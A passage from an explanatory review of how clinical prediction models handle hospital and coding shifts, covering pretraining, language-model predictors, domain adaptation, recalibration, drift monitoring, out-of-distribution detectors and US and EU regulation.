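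The main difficulty is choosing the penalty, γ. The usual approach is to hold out each training database in turn and pick the γ that works best on average. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which were reasonable for ordinary adult units but too small for the most dissimilar hospitals. The largest gains are therefore possible only if a hospital already knows the best γ, so it should expect smaller ones.

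How the groups were defined mattered less than the theory implies. For lactate, the linear version could improve predictions in Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital whether the groups were databases, individual patients or ICD codes, even though ICD codes are not valid groups under the theory because staff assign them at the end of a stay. This result is mildly encouraging for methods like ManyDG and UdonCare, which also group by patient or diagnosis. However, some of the benefit might come from ordinary regularisation. In the linear version, increasing ordinary regularisation tenfold reduced the best γ by about a factor of ten, so the two seem partly interchangeable.

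### Pretraining on large collections of records

Instead of adding a penalty, developers can train a network on a very large collection of records before it learns a particular task. In a 2023 study at Stanford, Guo and colleagues trained networks on up to 1.8 million patients to predict each patient's codes for the next day from all the earlier days. They then froze the network and used its summary of each patient as the input to a simple logistic regression. The regression predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and admission to intensive care.

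The baseline was a logistic regression that used the codes each patient had in various time windows. Both approaches were trained on data from 2009–2012 and tested on patients from up to nine years later. On the outcomes where performance visibly declined, AUROC fell by an average of 3% with the pretrained transformer and 7% with the baseline. The pretrained models also generally performed better before the shift, so their robustness didn't come at the expense of ordinary performance.

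Some of that advantage may come from the way the study represented codes. The pretrained network received each code together with its parents in the hierarchy, so H61.23 (impacted earwax in both ears) also counted as H61.2 and H61. When coders start using a new subcode, the network still receives a parent code that was in its training data. The logistic regression on codes did not include parent codes, but a hospital could add them with very little effort.

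Performance kept improving as the pretraining set grew from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million. But the smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, while the later test patients came from 2020–2021. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that more recent data may explain some of the gain. Pretraining on random samples of different sizes from the same years would separate the effect of size from that of recency.

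The pretraining task resembles next-visit diagnosis prediction, but the study measured drift only in the four other outcomes. Pretraining on older records, however many, also does not give a network outputs for codes introduced later.

### Language models as predictors

A general language model can take "heart failure" as input instead of the ICD-9 code 428 or the ICD-10 code I50, so a change of coding system need not make its inputs unfamiliar. It may also have learned that type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, a relationship that matching codes by title misses. *Grounded by Experience* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that treat codes as arbitrary identifiers generalise less well because they ignore what the codes mean.

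Their system, GHAR, uses two language-model agents. One reads the patient's history and decides whether it needs more information to make a prediction. If so, it chooses which kinds of medical relation to look up, such as those between diseases and the drugs that treat them, and the other agent searches a database of medical knowledge and summarises the results. Zhao and colleagues train the two agents together, rewarding accuracy and efficiency. GHAR predicts deterioration within 24 hours, readmission within 15 days and length of stay.

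The paper defines the inputs for predicting deterioration and length of stay to include the current visit's diagnoses and procedures. In MIMIC, these codes are assigned at discharge, so they can leak the outcome, as described earlier. Readmission is the fairer test because it uses only completed visits.

If such a system were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV to see whether it withstands a shift, the result would be hard to interpret because the datasets share some patients and differ in their mix of wards. In next-visit prediction, a small drop in performance could also mean that the model mostly repeats diagnoses from earlier visits, as Qwen3 seemed to do in *EviCare*'s comparison.

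### Whether the model has seen the test already

A language model's training data may include some of the test data. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to access MIMIC, so the full tables shouldn't be in text collected from the web. But small demonstration subsets are free to download, and many papers, tutorials and code repositories describe the patients in detail. A model is unlikely to have memorised most of the 85,000 or so patients in a large MIMIC-IV cohort. It could more easily have learned which diagnoses are common in Boston and which tend to occur together, and that is enough to reduce the effect of a shift.

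A language model can learn about the test period from its training text, even if that text contains no patient records. Text from 2024 covers the pandemic, the switch to ICD-10 and treatments introduced after 2013. If a model trained on that text is given only MIMIC patients from before 2014 and tested on later ones, the test doesn't recreate the situation of a hospital in 2013. A network trained from scratch on the earlier patients doesn't have this advantage, so comparing the two overstates how well the language model withstands the passage of time.

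Models pretrained on health records are easier to check, because their developers know which patients went in. Guo and colleagues removed all their validation and test patients from every pretraining set. For a commercial language model, a tester usually has only indirect checks:

- Give the model half of a real patient's code list and see whether it reproduces the rest exactly, more often than it does for an invented patient with similar diseases.
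- Repeat the test on records from a hospital that has never shared its data. If the language model's lead over a network trained from scratch disappears there, its MIMIC score probably owed something to familiarity.
- Use admissions from after the model's training data end. MIMIC-IV stops in 2022, so for current language models this means finding newer records elsewhere.

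## Adapting a model to a new hospital and monitoring it

A hospital that adopts an outside model usually has some records of its own. Domain adaptation means adjusting the model with those records, whether or not the hospital knows the patients' outcomes. The options depend mostly on how much local data the hospital has.

| Local data | What the hospital can do | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Match codes and units, then use the model unchanged | Nobody notices wrong probabilities |
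| Histories without outcomes | Make the network's features look alike at both hospitals | Removing real differences between the patients |
| A few hundred patients with outcomes | Recalibrate the probabilities, or train a small add-on | Too few cases of rarer diagnoses |
| Thousands | Fine-tune the model (continue its training on local patients) | Overfitting |
| Tens of thousands | Train a new model | Cost, and the loss of outside data on rare diseases |

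These boundaries are rough, partly because the number of cases matters more than the number of patients. For a next-visit model, a patient's outcome is known only after the patient returns.

### Adapting without outcomes

In *AdaDiag*, Zhang, Chen and Bui (2022) adapted a model that predicts a first diagnosis of heart failure at the next visit. They transferred it in both directions between MIMIC-IV (27,782 patients in Boston) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA, 18,736 patients). The inputs were abnormal laboratory tests, not diagnosis codes. The two hospitals shared only 139 test codes, out of 272 in Boston and 1,218 at UCLA.

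They first pretrained a transformer to fill in masked tests, using histories from both hospitals. They then trained it to predict heart failure with outcomes from one hospital only. As in DANN, they also trained a discriminator, but this one scores each patient's features and tries to make the average score differ between the hospitals. The size of that difference estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one hospital's features would have to move to match the other's. The transformer minimises

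heart-failure loss + 0.2 × estimated distance

The table gives AUROC for the move from Boston to UCLA.

| Training | MIMIC-IV | UCLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained on MIMIC-IV | 0.800 | 0.622 |
| With the discriminator | 0.798 | 0.646 |
| With pretraining | 0.800 | 0.682 |
| With both (AdaDiag) | 0.799 | 0.709 |

Pretraining alone is simpler than the discriminator alone and helped more, so a hospital with only unlabelled records might start with pretraining. However, the gain may not all come from the UCLA histories, because the study included no model pretrained only on Boston histories for comparison.

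As with the feature-matching methods described earlier, the predicted probabilities can still be wrong. Heart failure followed in 27.7% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 16.4% of the UCLA patients. If the features were perfectly matched, a model calibrated on MIMIC-IV would predict an average risk of about 28% at UCLA too, and correcting this would require outcome data from UCLA.

### Recalibrating with a few hundred outcomes

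Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its probabilities for one diagnosis. The usual formula works on log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

The intercept a raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. A slope b below 1 brings the highest and lowest predictions closer together, which helps when they are too extreme.

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients with known outcomes, and the model gave 300 of them a 10% risk of heart failure and the other 100 a 50% risk.

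| Predicted | Patients | Cases | Observed | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 36% | 30% |

The model predicted 80 cases, but 54 occurred. Changing only the intercept (a = −0.57, b = 1) corrects the total, but leaves the predictions too low for the first group and too high for the second. Fitting both the intercept and the slope gives a = −0.85 and b = 0.73, which lowers a prediction of 30% to 19%. The new predictions match both groups perfectly, but this is not evidence of a good recalibration, because two parameters can always be fitted to two groups.

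The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.45 to 1.00, so 54 cases are barely enough to show that the slope needed changing. With fewer cases, it is safer to adjust only the intercept. A diagnosis that 1% of patients get would have about four cases in this sample, too few to adjust even the intercept. A next-visit model predicts thousands of diagnoses this rare, so a small hospital can recalibrate only the predictions for common diagnoses.

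Retraining may not be worth the extra effort. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that retraining on recent patients can overfit and may do no better than recalibration. The licence for a commercial model may forbid both retraining and recalibration.

### Few-shot transfer

Few-shot transfer means adapting a pretrained model with only a few labelled local patients. Zhang's Taiwanese models, described earlier, adapted fairly well to Stanford patients this way. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, pretrained a larger model, EHR-FM, on over 3 million patients from Taiwan and 2 million from several US states. They tested it on the same benchmark, EHRSHOT, which has 6,739 Stanford patients.

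More than 20% of the medical codes did not match at first. Sun and colleagues used official conversion tables where these existed, and otherwise chose the code with the most similar description. EHR-FM then predicted six new diagnoses with a higher AUROC than a model of similar size pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, at nearly every training-set size from 1 to 128 examples per class. This is an impressive result for an outside model, but its pretraining data included US patients, so we can infer little from it about pretraining on Taiwanese records alone.

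A separate experiment isolates them. Sun and colleagues pretrained small models on different data, then fine-tuned each on US patients to predict 11 chronic diseases a year ahead. Each token is usually a single medical code.

| Pretraining data | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.884 | 0.290 |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.898 | 0.316 |
| 100 million US tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 | 0.325 |
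| 3 billion Taiwanese tokens, and the US tokens repeated 30 times | 0.912 | 0.334 |

Taiwanese records helped, but a US dataset one sixtieth the size helped more. Adding the Taiwanese records to the US ones gave a further gain, but it was so small that it could be due to chance.

The term "few-shot" also understates how many local records a hospital needs. The benchmark gives the model equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. If 1% of patients develop a disease, finding 128 cases requires knowing the outcomes of about 12,800 patients. Training on equal groups also produces probabilities that assume half of all patients get the disease, so they need recalibrating before use.

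Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, adapted a model from MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III. The model used discharge notes, drugs and test results to sort completed stays into three broad categories of main diagnosis. A medical language model turned each record into 5,376 numbers, and a simple classifier trained on MIMIC-IV predicted the category from them. Without adaptation, the classifier was 50.1–88.7% accurate on MIMIC-III, depending on the inputs.

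They then inserted an adapter, a small network that compresses the 5,376 numbers to 256 and computes a correction from those. The language model and the classifier stayed fixed. Accuracy reached 91.3% with 361 labelled MIMIC-III admissions and 92.5% with all of the roughly 7,200 training admissions.

Twenty times as many labels therefore added only about one point. But every version also used the full validation set of about 1,500 labelled admissions, so even the version with the fewest training labels needed nearly 1,900 in total. Part of the improvement over the unchanged classifier may come from scoring, since the two chose from different sets of categories. Both datasets come from one hospital, and identifying three kinds of illness from the notes of a completed stay is much easier than predicting the codes for the next visit.

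### When to keep, refit or drop an outside model

Londschien and colleagues, whose training method the previous section described, also measured which model works best as a hospital collects more data. They drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each of nine intensive-care databases. For each sample, they compared the unchanged outside model, the outside model refitted to the sample, and a new model trained on the sample alone. The models predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure, and future creatinine and lactate levels.

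Refitting is a cautious form of fine-tuning. For a linear model with outside coefficients β_source, it minimises

Σ (y_i − x_i β)² + α ‖β − β_source‖²

where the sum covers local patients and a large α keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones. For decision trees, it keeps the questions each tree asks and changes only the values at the ends of the branches. If the outside value is 0.40, the local patients suggest 0.20, and the outside value has a weight of 0.8, the new value is 0.36.

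They found three regimes.

| Regime | Best choice | Where it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very few local patients | Keep the outside model | Varies by hospital and outcome, with no general figure |
| More local patients | Refit the outside model | About 10,000–50,000 patients in five of the databases |
| Plenty of local patients | Drop it and train a new one | – |

In those five databases, a new model needed about 1,500–15,000 local patients to match the unchanged outside model. Reaching that number is not enough reason to drop the outside model, because a hospital with 5,000 patients might train a new model that beats the unchanged one and still do better by refitting the outside model.

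For the most dissimilar hospitals, outside data were worth far less. At the Chinese children's hospital, they were worth as little as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine or lactate. Londschien and colleagues also cite a study in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data, so a few more local patients may help more than a much bigger outside collection.

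The upper figures are the least certain because Londschien and colleagues extended the curves beyond the data for databases with too few patients to reach the third regime. Amsterdam, for example, had only 8,946 patients for the creatinine task.

The numbers also don't carry over directly to next-visit diagnoses. An intensive-care patient provides many training examples, about 56 each for kidney injury in MIMIC-III, while a patient with two admissions provides only one for next-visit diagnosis. A diagnosis model must also learn thousands of outcomes. A hospital with 7,000 returning patients, such as the MIMIC-III hospital, would therefore probably do best to refit the model. It can check this by plotting the same three curves from its own records.

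### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

Adaptation fits a model to data from one period, so the hospital has to keep checking it. A model that predicts diagnoses at the next visit can be scored only after patients return, and those who return soonest are usually sicker. To compare months fairly, the hospital needs to wait a fixed time after each visit, such as a year, and compare the model's performance only on patients who returned within that time.

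The model's inputs are available immediately and can give an early warning. Useful measures are the number of codes per admission, the frequencies of the most common codes, the average predicted risk, and the share of codes that the model has no entry for. That share would have jumped within days of the switch to ICD-10. Davis and colleagues advise against updating a model when its inputs change unless the change also affects accuracy in a way that matters to patients.

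At their own hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, they tracked the number of flagged patients per true case for a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the figure rose abruptly, and the median from then on was 136. It rose because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patient, the median was still 22. A team that saw only the overall figure might have retrained a model that was working as well as before.

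Monitoring charts should show the main patient groups separately and record changes in how staff use the model. Clinicians may notice that a model is failing before it shows up on any chart, so they need an easy way to report it.

### Setting alarm limits

A common rule raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from what the model predicts. Suppose a hospital makes 200 predictions a month for one diagnosis, with an average risk of 10%. The expected number of cases is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the rule raises an alarm if there are fewer than 8 cases or more than 32.

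If the rate doubled, as in the flu-winter example, the alarm would usually go off in the first month. A rise from 10% to 13% would set it off in only about 9% of months and could easily go unnoticed for a year. Pooling six months of data narrows the limits to 89–151 cases, and the same rise would then cross them about two times in three.

At large hospitals, tests for drift can flag changes too small to matter clinically. With 20,000 predictions a month, a rise from 10% to 10.7% would usually trigger an alarm but would hardly change anyone's care. Davis and colleagues note that these tests look for statistically significant changes, and that clinically important ones are harder to define. Errors matter most near the threshold at which staff act, so the hospital should decide beforehand how large an error there would justify an update.

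It is better to monitor a few diagnoses that staff act on and pool the rest than to monitor every code separately. With 1,000 codes and limits at three standard deviations, about three would raise a false alarm each month even if nothing had changed. Small hospitals may still have too few cases, and Davis and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could monitor models jointly through regional networks for exchanging health records.

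### When predictions change the outcome

A useful prediction leads staff to act, which changes the outcomes the hospital later uses to judge the model. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of pneumonia. The ward gives extra care to everyone above 30%, which halves the risk, so 20 of them get pneumonia instead of 40. The model now appears to predict twice as many cases as occur.

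If the hospital recalibrates the model on outcomes that extra care improved, similar patients will get a prediction of 20% instead of a correct warning. The ward will stop giving them extra care, and their pneumonia rate will return to 40%.

When the outcome is a diagnosis code, acting on a model's predictions can make the model look more accurate than it is. A prediction of heart failure may prompt a heart scan, and the scan may find mild disease that nobody would otherwise have coded. Patients with a low predicted risk don't get the scan, so any mild disease they have goes unrecorded.

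Running the model for some months before staff see its predictions gives a baseline that the predictions haven't affected. After launch, the hospital should record who saw each prediction and what they did, and compare patients just above the alarm threshold with those just below it. These steps don't fully solve the problem that predictions change care, and so change the data later used to update the model. Davis and colleagues list methods for updating models under such feedback among the main research gaps.

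### Flagging unfamiliar patients

Another safeguard is to have software withhold a prediction when a patient is too unlike the training patients. Density detectors learn what training records look like. The autoencoder described earlier is one. Distance detectors work on the prediction network's features f, often with the Mahalanobis distance

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ is the training patients' average and Σ their covariance, so a difference counts for more if training patients vary little in that direction. Confidence detectors look only at the output, and treat a patient as familiar if the top probability is close to 100%.

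*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on intensive-care data from eICU and MIMIC-IV. Detectors that needed a prediction network used one that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors for separating familiar patients from unfamiliar ones. In the age test, the familiar patients were those over 70, and in the ward test, they were those whose first unit was the cardiac intensive-care unit.

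| Detector | eICU-trained, MIMIC-IV unfamiliar | MIMIC-IV-trained, eICU unfamiliar | Other wards, MIMIC-IV | Other ages, MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Mahalanobis distance, residual network | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Confidence, simple network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Confidence, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

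The near-perfect scores between databases are less useful than they look, because a detector trained at one hospital and moved to another would flag almost everyone, and staff would learn only that the hospitals differ. The inputs included how many times staff took each measurement, so the detectors may have responded more to recording habits than to illness.

Within one database, the detectors could barely distinguish patients over 70 from younger ones, but a hospital concerned about age can check the patient's age directly.

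The score of 0.134 means the simple network was usually more confident about unfamiliar patients than about familiar ones, a problem that also appeared in some of Avati and colleagues' tests. Multiplying one measurement by 1,000 had a similar effect. In eICU, the simple network's confidence scored 0.142 at detecting the altered records, while the autoencoder scored 0.900. Density detectors may be most useful for catching wrong units and broken data feeds.

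Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why better detectors may still miss some unfamiliar cases. In an experiment on images, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.537 at detecting the dogs, because the training did not require features that separate dogs from cats. Similarly, training a network to predict death does not require it to keep features that distinguish a rare disease from a common one with the same death rate.

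Low confidence also does not necessarily mean that a patient differs from those in the training data. If half of all patients with a certain common history get heart failure again, a good model should predict 50% for each of them. A detector based on confidence would flag them all, even though the training data contain many such patients.

A patient unlike those in the training data may still get a good prediction. Avati and colleagues trained models only on men, and those models ranked women's risk of death about as well as models trained on women. It is more dangerous to trust a wrong prediction because the patient resembles those in the training data. When a hospital changes how it codes kidney failure, its patients' histories may at first look the same as before, even though the predictions are already wrong.

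The heart-valve model described earlier made larger errors on unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest using it at Hospitals 2 and 3, where few patients were unfamiliar, and withholding predictions for those few. They would rather adapt it at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where a large share of patients would otherwise get poor predictions. This advice is sensible, but if unfamiliar patients are also sicker, withholding predictions means that people who may most need a warning don't get one.

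Before relying on a detector of unusual records, a hospital should check that the model makes more wrong predictions on the records it flags. The hospital can flag the most unfamiliar tenth of past patients and compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on the rest. It should then flag a tenth by a simple rule, such as the most codes or the highest age, because the detector adds nothing if that rule finds as many errors.

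### What US and EU law asks

US and EU law place most duties on a model's maker. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the maker of a medical device get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so that updates that follow the plan need no new application. Since 2016, the Act has excluded some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves.

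The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Hospitals and other organisations that use such a system must monitor it and make sure that any input data they control suit its purpose. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the maker planned it in advance and the first assessment covered it. These duties do not apply yet. Neither Act explicitly requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it.
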